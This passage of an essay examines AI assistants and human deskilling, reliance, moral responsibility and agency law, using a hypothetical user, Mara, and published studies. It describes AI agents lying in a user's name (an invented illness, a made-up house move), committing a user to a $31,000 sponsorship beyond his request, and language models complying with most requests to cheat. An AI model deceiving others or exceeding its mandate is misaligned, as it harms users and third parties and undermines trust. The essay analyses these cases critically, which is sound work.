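There is better evidence about skills that people never form, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost. One group used only textbooks and notes, another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor. Knowledge at Wharton explains that GPT Tutor used input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers.

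GPT Base raised pupils' grades during practice by 48%, and GPT Tutor by 127%. But when the pupils worked without help, those who had practised with GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot. GPT Tutor largely removed this harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used the unrestricted version as a "crutch". The experiment can't separate the protective effect of the hints from that of the teachers' input, because GPT Tutor had both.

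Adults at work show a similar pattern. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers completed two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant able to write the full solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average.

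Shen and Tamkin attribute much of the difference to errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
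| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked for explanations scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But these groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the keenest learners may have been the ones who asked more questions. The quiz also came right after the tasks, while real skills take months to form. Anthropic, where both researchers worked, notes that participants knew a quiz was coming, which may have made them more attentive than someone working to a deadline.

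*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people also become more willing to give up. In the first experiment, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available, then lost it without warning and faced three more. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

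These gaps were probably overestimates. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with GPT-5 could meet that requirement by copying answers. The exclusions, including those for inattention, removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and 6 of the 191 with AI. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this problem by using a test beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank to 71% against 77%, and the gap in skipped problems was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

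Within the AI group of that second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. Their earlier scores had not differed significantly, but these participants too had chosen how to use the software. They also gained nothing from a correct answer and lost nothing by skipping a fraction problem, so their skipping is weak evidence about how people behave when they care about the task.

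Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that people learn less when software gives them answers. They provide much less evidence about whether people lose skills they have already mastered, and none followed anyone long enough to show what happens after years of reliance.

### Reliance a person would endorse

Learning less is a loss only if the skill was worth having. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic bases that judgment on the person's own view, accepting reliance that she "would endorse on reflection". Under the constitution, Claude should not foster reliance that isn't in her genuine interest, and should treat a request differently if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities.

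Anthropic's example is a person who wants a piece of code without learning how to write it. Suppose Mara needs a script to rename 400 holiday photos by date. The test gives a clear result because she would be glad to leave this to software whether she was asked today or in ten years. She can also check the script's work by opening the folder.

A student's essay is a harder case. Suppose a student asks an assistant to write his essay on the causes of the First World War the night before it is due. He might regret it by the end of term, but he might not if he is training as an engineer and considers the compulsory history course a waste of time. His reliance would then pass the test even though his teacher calls it cheating, because the test covers only the person who relies on the assistant. Universities and employers also use his grade to judge what he can do, so honesty gives the assistant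 a reason to refuse even if he would always endorse the arrangement. If a student nurse has an assistant do her exercises on drug doses, her future patients also have an interest in her skill.

Reliance on an assistant for emotional support is hard to judge one conversation at a time. After a separation, Mara talks to her assistant most nights at one in the morning, when she would not wake a friend. Anthropic wants Claude to offer such support while showing that it cares about the user having other people to turn to. Mara would probably endorse any one of these conversations, but she might not endorse a year of them in which she stopped phoning her sister. She never makes that choice in a single conversation, so she has to reflect on the whole pattern. An assistant that keeps a record of past conversations can at least point the pattern out to her. Someone with no sister to phone may have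 no other support, and could endorse much heavier reliance on reflection.

The test works worst when relying on software changes the standards a person judges it by. Suppose Mara used to spend an evening on a condolence letter, looking for the one memory that would mean something to the family. After three years of having software draft her letters, she sends four pleasant sentences and thinks that is enough. When asked to reflect, she endorses the drafts, though five years ago she would have been ashamed of them.

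Mara's earlier view shouldn't override her present one, because people also drop standards for good reasons, and she may have been too hard on herself. But if only her present view counts, any reliance becomes justified once it has lasted long enough to change her standards. Her future view might be wiser, but nobody can know it yet.

John Stuart Mill faced a similar difficulty in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that the people to ask which of two pleasures is better are those who know both. He answered the objection that some people know the higher pleasures and still sink into the lower ones by saying that they had usually lost the capacity for the higher ones first, through lack of use. By this reasoning, Mara's verdict on the drafts counts for most while she can still write the letter herself. She could write the next one without help, compare it with a draft and then decide, though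 her first unaided letter in three years may be clumsy and make the draft look better than it should.

### The calculator objection

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful because they would stop exercising their memories. The king may well have been right, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get those memories back. People who are relaxed about deskilling usually make the same point with the pocket calculator:

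1. People have repeatedly given up skills to tools.
2. They gained more than they lost.
3. AI assistants resemble those tools in the ways that matter.
4. So people will gain more than they lose by giving up skills to assistants.

People only partly gave up arithmetic skills when they adopted calculators. Schools went on teaching arithmetic, and most adults who use a calculator still know that 19 × 21 can't be 4,000. In a 2003 review of 54 studies, Aimee Ellington found that calculators did not hinder pupils' mathematical skills, and that those skills improved when pupils used calculators in both lessons and tests. This is good evidence for combining a tool with teaching, but not for dropping the skill.

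Past tools often brought large gains, but these did not always go to the people who lost the skill. Power looms gave millions of people cheaper cloth, but handloom weavers could no longer earn a living from their craft. People also tend to abandon tools whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits, so judging past tools by the ones still in use overstates how beneficial they were.

Much of the objection depends on how closely an assistant resembles a calculator. A calculator almost never makes a mistake, and its maker can't change it after the sale. It does one narrow job, and the user still decides which numbers to multiply and what to do with the result. An assistant makes mistakes, changes with each update and can take over many abilities at once. If Mara hands over her correspondence, she stops practising not only spelling but also tact, remembering what matters to people and deciding what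 to tell them.

The objection therefore holds only for some tasks. Converting currencies and formatting a list of references are much like arithmetic, and people who lose those skills will probably never miss them. The objection is weaker where people need the skill for something the software can't do for them.

### Where people still need the skill

One such use is checking the software. The programmers who had AI help fell furthest behind the others in finding errors, the ability they would need to review code that AI has written. If junior programmers learn this way, their company may eventually have nobody who can tell good code from bad.

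But checking something often takes less skill than making it. Mara can check that a lock works without knowing how to build one, and that her photos are in order without reading the script. A second program may also check better than she does, as Anthropic's automated reviewer did with dangerous commands. The case for keeping a skill is strong when only someone with that skill can recognise a mistake, as in a legal argument or a diagnosis, and weak when anyone can tell from the result whether the software worked.

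People also need a skill if they have to take over when the software fails. A rough calculation shows when it is worth maintaining. Let *k* be the yearly cost of staying in practice, *f* the chance in a year that a person has to manage alone, and *H* the loss if she can't. She should keep practising when

*fH* > *k*.

For Mara's refunds, practice means filing one claim a year by hand, which takes an hour worth $25. If she has a one in twenty chance each year of having to make a $400 claim without help, *fH* is $20, which is less than $25, so she may as well let the skill lapse. For a doctor, *H* includes a patient's undetected cancer, so practice is worthwhile even if the software seldom fails.

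The result for Mara assumes that she can't ask someone else. A friend who knows the rules would make *H* smaller still, just as most drivers manage without knowing how to repair a car because mechanics can do it. The same reasoning can fail for a whole society, because if beginners hand over the work they would have learned from, there will be fewer experts to call in twenty years. An outage may also affect millions of users at once, and they would all need the few people who still know how to cope.

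Some skills help people know what they want and what they owe one another. Shannon Vallor called the loss of these skills moral deskilling in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Following Aristotle, she argued that good character depends on moral skills, which people learn much as they learn a craft, through repeated practice in real situations. Robots that care for the sick or elderly, one of her examples, could relieve exhausted relatives, but relatives who never give care may miss a chance to learn patience and empathy.

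Mara practises such skills when she has to tell a client that she will miss his deadline. She has to imagine how he will take it, decide how much of the blame is hers and find words that are honest without being brutal. If the assistant always writes these messages, she may become worse at noticing when she has let someone down. Better software would not fully solve this problem. She can check a route by seeing whether it gets her there, but judging whether an apology was fair takes some of the same moral skill as writing it.

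The argument has limits, however. Most messages an assistant writes need no moral skill, and Mara still has colleagues, friends and a family to practise with. Some people were never good at difficult conversations, and those around them may be better off receiving the assistant's drafts. Vallor herself thought technology could also build moral skills. Mara could use her assistant to rehearse a hard conversation with her sister and then have it herself. The experiments on fractions and code didn't measure anything like tact, so nobody yet knows how much practice people can hand over to an assistant before their tact gets worse.

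### When an assistant should teach

Liu and colleagues want developers to design AI to support people's long-term abilities as well as to help with the task at hand. They compare a good assistant to a mentor, who sometimes holds back an answer so that the student can find it. The comparison fits Mara's case less well, because a student has usually asked the mentor to make her better at something, while Mara asked her assistant to sort out a flight.

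An assistant that withholds help for a user's own good can be accused of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their benefit. The charge is serious because users may know things about their lives that the assistant doesn't. A dyslexic man who asks for a corrected letter, for example, may have spent twenty years on spelling lessons and not want another. Anthropic's document warns Claude against both paternalism and harmful reliance, but it gives no formula for weighing one against the other.

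An assistant can avoid much of the conflict by offering to teach while still helping. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked for code with explanations took four and a half minutes longer than those who only had the code written, but learned far more. An assistant can put a short explanation beside the finished work that the user can skip. It can also ask once whether the user wants to learn a recurring task, and remember the answer. Shen and Tamkin note that some products already have a separate learning mode, so users can make this choice in advance.

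Offers to explain will not help everyone, because the people who most need an explanation may be the most likely to skip it. Stronger measures are justified when someone has already agreed to learn. A pupil in a mathematics course should get hints first, as with GPT Tutor, because the school set the exercise for practice and the answer has no other use. An adult can do the same for herself by telling her assistant not to show her a solution until she has tried. She should be able to cancel that instruction unless other people depend on her skill. A hospital can reasonably require its doctors to do some examinations without AI, even if they object. The charge of paternalism has little force in that case because the requirement is mainly meant to protect patients.

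For most other tasks, the assistant should do what its user asks. On the night her flight is cancelled, Mara needs a seat and has no time to learn about passengers' rights. When her assistant sends her the refund the next morning, it could add two sentences explaining why the airline owed her cash and where she would have claimed it herself.

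## Who is morally responsible for what the software does

Suppose Mara's client finds out that she was never ill and asks why she lied to him. She can truthfully say that she didn't write the message, but that may not satisfy him, since it came from her address and her assistant sent it while doing a task for her. The deployer can say that she gave the assistant access to her email, and the developer can say that it only supplied a model. All three contributed to the lie, but whether any of them is responsible for it depends partly on what "responsible" means.

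### Five meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) about a drunken sea captain, in which "responsible" changes meaning from sentence to sentence. Five meanings of the word matter here.

A person can be responsible for causing something without being to blame for it. Mara helped to cause the false message by typing "sort it out", but the airline also helped to cause it by cancelling her flight, and nobody would blame the airline for the lie.

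An act can also be attributed to a person because it shows what she values. Gary Watson's *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) distinguishes this from whether others may hold her accountable for the act. A lie that Mara neither wrote nor knew about is almost no evidence of how honest she is, though her three-word instruction may show that she is hasty.

Sometimes a person has to explain what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that friends and relatives ask each other for explanations all the time, often without meaning to blame anyone. They ask why someone was late or turned down a job. The client's question to Mara may start out this way.

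Deserving blame takes more. The person must have done something wrong, with no justification or excuse.

Finally, someone may have to put things right without deserving any blame. If a toddler pulls a vase off a café shelf while his father watches him as closely as anyone could, the father will still apologise and offer to pay. In *Moral Luck* (1981), Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander wouldn't, and people would think less of him if he shrugged the death off.

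### The argument that nobody is to blame

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. On his account, people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.

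Machines that keep learning after the sale disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a business meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The lift also learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of how it works, not a defect.

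Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies similar reasoning to weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Its programmers could neither predict nor control that choice, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer did not choose the target, and the machine itself is hard to punish. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because in a just war it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths.

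Applied to assistants, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough knowledge of what was happening and enough control over it.
2. When an assistant acts on its own plan, it can do harm that no person knew enough about or had enough control over.
3. The assistant cannot deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for that harm.

This applies to Mara's assistant even if it learns nothing, because it makes its own plans and nobody could list in advance everything it might do in response to "sort it out".

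### Weak points in the argument

The requirement of knowledge is too strict. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee because he didn't read the chart deserves blame even though he didn't know of the mistake, because he should have known. Someone who argues that there is a responsibility gap therefore has to show that nobody should have known or taken more care, which is much harder than showing that nobody knew.

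Blame can also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment he hits a cyclist, but he had control when he started drinking. Similarly, blame for what software does might trace back to the decision to deploy it or delegate to it. Sparrow considers this reply. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will miss and is responsible when they do. Sparrow grants that this comparison may work for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but thinks it fails for one that really chooses its own targets. An assistant that invents an excuse seems closer to the merely unpredictable weapon, unless it makes choices in some stronger sense that would relieve its makers of responsibility. Sparrow leaves open whether even weapons can make such choices.

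But tracing puts users at fault only if their earlier choice was wrong. Drinking before driving is wrong, whereas asking an assistant to rebook a flight usually isn't. People also don't seem to hold it against each other when they merely delegate. In an experiment reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people treated their partners about equally well whether the partners had chosen to let a language model decide for them or the model had taken over their decisions at random.

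People can often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing how it will happen. Matthias also imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then injures a small child. Nobody predicted that it would gallop, but anyone who builds a toy that runs around a living room can foresee that it may hit a child, and can limit its speed. The lift's manufacturer could likewise have set a maximum waiting time.

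This objection needs care, because everyone can foresee that "something will go wrong". A description of a harm helps assign blame if it is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "The assistant may tell people false things in its user's name" is specific enough, since a deployer can hold messages until the user has seen them.

Sometimes harm happens even though people took every reasonable precaution. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare this to the collapse of a properly built bridge. They argue that nobody is to blame, and that society can accept this as long as the risk was as low as technology allowed and nobody had to bear too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for AI. That reply is fair for now, but the disagreement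 seems possible to resolve.

Most people accept that software can't deserve blame. Sparrow argues that holding something responsible makes sense only if we can imagine punishing or rewarding it. Luciano Floridi's *AI as Agency without Intelligence* (2025) treats AI as a new form of agency that requires no mind. Such software can act on its surroundings and adapt to them without understanding anything. On this view, we can accurately say that the assistant sent the message, not just that Mara used a tool to send it. That doesn't make the assistant blameworthy, because an agent without a mind has no intentions to condemn, though its makers can correct it or switch it off.

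Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that nobody deserves blame. Somebody, like the father in the café, may still have to explain what happened or repair the damage. Matthias himself notes that when accidents are nobody's fault, society shares their costs through taxes and insurance. A company could also promise in advance to put right whatever its assistant does wrong.

### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

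Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard describes responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. When blame doesn't fit, people can still demand an explanation or correct whatever went wrong, including the machine. This is convincing about responsibility as a whole but less so about blame, because updating the software doesn't give an answer to someone who has been badly hurt and wants to know who wronged him.

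*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) also argues that the danger lies in people shedding their responsibility rather than in the independence of machines. It compares modern AI with artificial servants from legend, such as the golem, and places responsibility "unambiguously" with people and institutions. Such comparisons can't support so definite a conclusion. The golem of Prague had one maker, but Mara's assistant may have two or three companies behind it, and it is hard to decide which of them should be held responsible.

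Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think there are four gaps in responsibility. The one Matthias described is a gap in culpability, or blame. It isn't entirely new, because large organisations have long divided work among so many people that nobody seems to be at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to escape blame will take less care, that victims will be less likely to get compensation, and that angry people may look for a scapegoat.

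A second gap opens when people can no longer explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor can't tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis. Mara is in this position when her client asks why she claimed to be ill. The third gap is similar but affects public bodies, whose software may be run by private contractors who can't or won't say why it refused someone benefits. The fourth gap opens when people who build or use AI don't realise they have a duty to prevent future harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager who sincerely believes that limiting her product's bad effects isn't her job.

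This last gap can produce the others. If nobody at the deployer thinks it is their job to ask what the assistant tells other people, nobody will know enough to prevent a lie or explain one afterwards. Their ignorance is a poor excuse, because it results from their failure to ask.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He considers choices in which every option sacrifices something important. People can pretend that nothing was lost, make the choice and live with it, or leave it to someone else, who then carries the burden. A machine could make such choices without anyone carrying that burden, but only if people accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

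His argument is fairly strong for a doctor who has one intensive-care bed and two patients with an equal claim to it. It is weaker if somebody still has to choose the software's rule, because that person faces the same tragic choice in general terms. It also gives no reason to welcome a gap in Mara's case, because a late arrival didn't force anyone to choose between two evils, and the truth would have served her well.

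### When the nearest person takes the blame

People can also be unfairly blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

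One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Many early accounts blamed the operators. The presidential commission that investigated the accident agreed that they had made mistakes, but also criticised their training, the design of the control room and the failure to pass on lessons from an earlier incident.

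Mara's tap on "approve" puts her in a similar position to the operators, because the deployer can say that she accepted the voucher. If the deployer knows how rarely people read such screens, it knows that her tap is evidence of consent but a weak check on the software. But the operators' panel misled them, whereas the text on Mara's phone was accurate, and she could have read it in a few seconds and refused. So it is fair to give her some of the blame. Blaming her would be much less fair if the screen had asked only "Accept the airline's offer?" and put the waiver two links away.

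The false message is a clearer example of a moral crumple zone. Mara never saw it, so anyone who blames her just because it carried her name is blaming the person nearest to the lie.

### Meaningful human control

Mara's tap gave her the final decision on the voucher but little morally significant control over it. Philosophers have tried to define this kind of control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) started from a demand in the debate on military robots that people should stay in control of decisions about lethal force, and therefore responsible for them. Policy-makers had no detailed account of what such control involves. Adding a person does not guarantee it, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes, especially if the system is too fast for that person to supervise.

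Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends more on whether the system's behaviour changes when a person's reasons change than on her direct causal influence. Mara can therefore have meaningful control over a train booking she never saw, if the assistant followed her standing rules, but lack it over a voucher she approved.

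The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to a proper moral understanding in at least one person who designs or uses it. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study with physicians, quotes both conditions and adds that somebody has to decide whose reasons count, and which ones. In the case of the false message, the assistant ignored a relevant reason, the client's interest in the truth. An assistant that responded only to Mara's wish to avoid embarrassment might well invent an illness.

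We can test tracking by imagining that Mara had different reasons. Suppose she needed $400 for rent that week, and her emails made this obvious. If the assistant would still have chosen the voucher, it was not tracking her reasons. Her tap did not correct this, because she would still have tapped if the offer had been twice as bad.

Tracing gives a more complicated result. Mara could have understood the waiver, and she knew that her approval meant something, so the loss of her refund traces partly to her. It may also trace to the deployer, because if the screen's designer knew that tired users approve almost anything, the designer understood better than Mara what the button would do. But neither of them had thought about this particular refund, so two companies and a customer may have taken part in a decision that cost Mara $400 without anyone considering whether it was a good idea.

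### Cheating through a machine

Mara did not want to deceive anyone. For other users, delegation may make it easier to do what they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which American participants saw ten die rolls and reported the numbers, earning one cent for each point they reported. The real rolls added up to 35, so a participant who reported ten sixes got 60 cents, 25 more than she was due.

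Some of the 597 participants in the first experiment reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a simple program report them, and instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, or setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
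| By themselves | 95% |
| Through a program, with a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Through a program, with a set of examples | about 50% |
| Through a program, with a dial | about 15% |

A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can hardly avoid seeing themselves that way, but someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to mention lying.

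The figure for the dial needs some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. A person who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the amounts people reported, so the number of settings can't fully explain the results. The sums were also tiny, and people may behave differently when more money or a real victim is involved.

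A vague instruction isn't much of an excuse, though it may feel more innocent than an explicit one. When the researchers asked a separate group what the program would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. So people who chose the dishonest examples probably had a good idea of what it would do. The gap argument doesn't apply to them, because they had the knowledge and control that blame requires.

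Köbis and colleagues also compared human and machine helpers. They had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both, then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to a language model, GPT-4. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than humans. The researchers then repeated the comparison, replacing the die game with a tax game in which people declared their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, human helpers carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

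A general reminder that dishonesty is wrong had little effect on most of the models in the die game. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best. A user who wants to cheat won't add such a ban, so the deployer would have to write one for every kind of task. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

A human helper can refuse an instruction on moral grounds. If a manager tells his secretary to backdate a contract, she may say no, and she shares the blame if she agrees. Software that always complies removes this check. The developer decides what the software will refuse, so the developer takes on part of the responsibility the secretary had, while the manager's share stays the same.

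### A proxy that acts as its user would

In these experiments, people seem to have cheated more when the machine gave them some distance from the lie. Very close personalisation might also weaken moral scrutiny, but by reducing that distance. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft, describes an investor whose trading software has learned from three years of her transactions and begins to exploit less-informed traders. She can see the trades, but they look like her own competent strategy, so it doesn't occur to her to stop them. The draft predicts that users will be slower to notice harm when their software fits them closely, but this still needs testing.

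A user whose software learned its habits from her is arguably more responsible for what it does than a user of a standard product. Its behavior shows something about her character. She is in the best position to guess what it will do, and she benefits from how closely it fits her. It would also be inconsistent for her to take credit for its best trades but deny responsibility for its worst.

This is a good argument that she should explain the harm and help repair it, but a weaker argument for blaming her. A program that copies people also copies habits they are trying to break, and it may apply them where they would have stopped themselves. Someone who pleads a headache to get out of a party might never make that excuse to a client. If the software's familiarity makes its misconduct harder to notice, she has a partial excuse, at least until something alerts her to the problem. She deserves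 more blame if she trained the software on conduct she knew was wrong, or noticed the pattern and let it continue.

### How Anthropic shares out responsibility

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic describes itself as "ultimately responsible" for the model, but it also assigns some responsibility to businesses and users. Businesses that build products on Claude take on responsibility for its appropriate use on their platforms when they accept Anthropic's usage policies. If a user gets help by telling Claude something false, at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm shifts to that user.

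Anthropic also generally holds Claude to a higher standard when Claude acts on its own judgement than when it follows an instruction, and considers harm Claude does directly worse than harm another person freely does with its help. It compares Claude to a financial adviser, who is more culpable if he moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted than if the client told him to. By these standards, the invented illness is about as bad as a small lie can be, because nobody asked for it and the assistant itself sent it to the client.

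This division is sensible, but it leaves two things unsettled. Anthropic cites its ultimate responsibility for Claude to explain why Claude should trust it more than other businesses, which isn't the same as promising to repair the damage Claude does. The developer's and deployer's responsibilities also overlap, so each could blame the other. The developer could say that the deployer accepted the usage policies, and the deployer could say that the developer is ultimately responsible, unless each accepts that the other's share does not reduce its own.

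### Who is to blame in Mara's case

One person's blame for a harm doesn't shrink because someone else is also to blame. If two farm workers each forget to check the same gate and the sheep get out, neither is less careless because the other forgot too. Repair can be divided between them, because the farmer needs to get his sheep back only once. So Mara's carelessness doesn't excuse her assistant's deployer, even though she should get her $400 back only once.

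The deployer deserves most of the blame for the lie, assuming its default settings let the assistant email strangers without approval. It could foresee that an assistant might write something false, and a confirmation screen would have given Mara a chance to stop it. The developer also deserves some blame if it knew that its model tended to invent excuses and did too little about it. In Anthropic's trading experiment, for example, an agent made up a story about having just moved house. Mara deserves very little blame. She gave a hasty instruction to a product sold for such errands, and she had no particular reason to expect a lie. But the client dealt with her, so she owes him the truth, and the deployer owes her an account of what happened that she can pass on.

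She deserves more of the blame for the voucher, because she approved it without reading a clear warning. This was imprudent, but it didn't wrong anyone else, since she mostly hurt herself. The deployer still acted wrongly if it relied on a warning screen to protect a refund when it knew that its users seldom read such screens. Blame for the extra fare depends on the amount, as her implied permission did. A deployer that lets its assistant spend hundreds of dollars more without asking is careless with her money, even though she set no limit.

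Some changes to the facts would shift the blame. If the deployer earned a commission on vouchers and hid it, it would be mainly to blame for the lost refund, however carelessly Mara tapped. If she had typed "tell him whatever you have to", she would be much more like the people who turned the dial towards profit, and would share the blame for the lie. The same might be true if the assistant had learned from old emails in which she claimed a dozen illnesses she never had.

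The makers might also have done everything anyone could reasonably ask. Suppose they had tested the assistant on a million cancelled trips, found one invented excuse and fixed its cause, but a different one still reached Mara's client. Then perhaps nobody would deserve blame, and there would be a real gap in responsibility. The gap would be small, since the client could still get an explanation and an apology.

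Mara's own responsibility changes once she learns what the assistant wrote. If she leaves its settings as they are and it invents another illness for her, she can no longer say she had no reason to expect it.

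## Who is legally bound and who pays

If Mara asks for her refund, the airline will say she waived it, and a court would have to decide whether the waiver binds her. Whether anyone has to compensate her, or a stranger her assistant harmed, is a separate question. A deal can bind Mara and still leave her with a claim against the company that supplied the assistant. A company may also have to pay even if nobody is morally to blame.

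### When a representative binds a principal

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of American agency law, describes several ways an agent (the representative) can bind a principal (the person represented) to a deal. An agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to make the deal. He has apparent authority if the other party reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that he may act for her. A sales manager whose company has privately told him to sell nothing above $10,000 can therefore still bind it to a $15,000 sale if the customer has no reason to know of the limit. Even if the agent had neither kind of authority, the principal can ratify the deal by accepting it afterwards, provided she knows the important facts.

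*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a real dispute that tests these rules. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

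A human agent would have lacked actual authority for this deal, because an agent asked to arrange meetings couldn't reasonably believe that Heyneman wanted to spend $31,000. Apparent authority is harder to rule out. Heyneman had let the agent write to strangers for him, and the businessman may have assumed that it could also agree a price. But the agent's own claims wouldn't establish apparent authority, since the businessman's belief has to come from something Heyneman did. Heyneman doesn't seem to have ratified the sponsorship.

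However, American agency law does not treat software as an agent. Under the Restatement, agency is a relation between persons who both consent to it, and software can't consent. It also can't bear the liabilities of a human agent. Someone who claims authority he doesn't have must normally compensate the other party for the loss, but nobody can sue a software assistant, and it has no money. The Restatement's commentary therefore treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way that neither the user nor the designer expected.

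This approach ensures that somebody is legally responsible for the deal, but it protects the user less than agency law would. A principal can sometimes escape a deal because her agent exceeded his authority. Software treated as an instrument has no authority to exceed, so Mara may be bound to a deal with the airline even if her assistant ignored a limit she set.

### Contracts that software makes

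The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, calls programs like Mara's assistant "electronic agents". The term covers any program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without human review, including an airline's booking system. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. A program can also form a contract with an individual who is free to refuse and has reason to know that her actions will complete the deal. The section establishes only that these contracts can exist, and other law determines what they mean and whether their terms are enforceable.

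Under Section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's program can avoid being bound by the result if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also report it promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it. The rule can protect someone who types 11 instead of 1 into an order form with no confirmation page. It covers only human error, so someone whose own software made the mistake has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely helps if the other party neither caused the mistake nor had reason to notice it.

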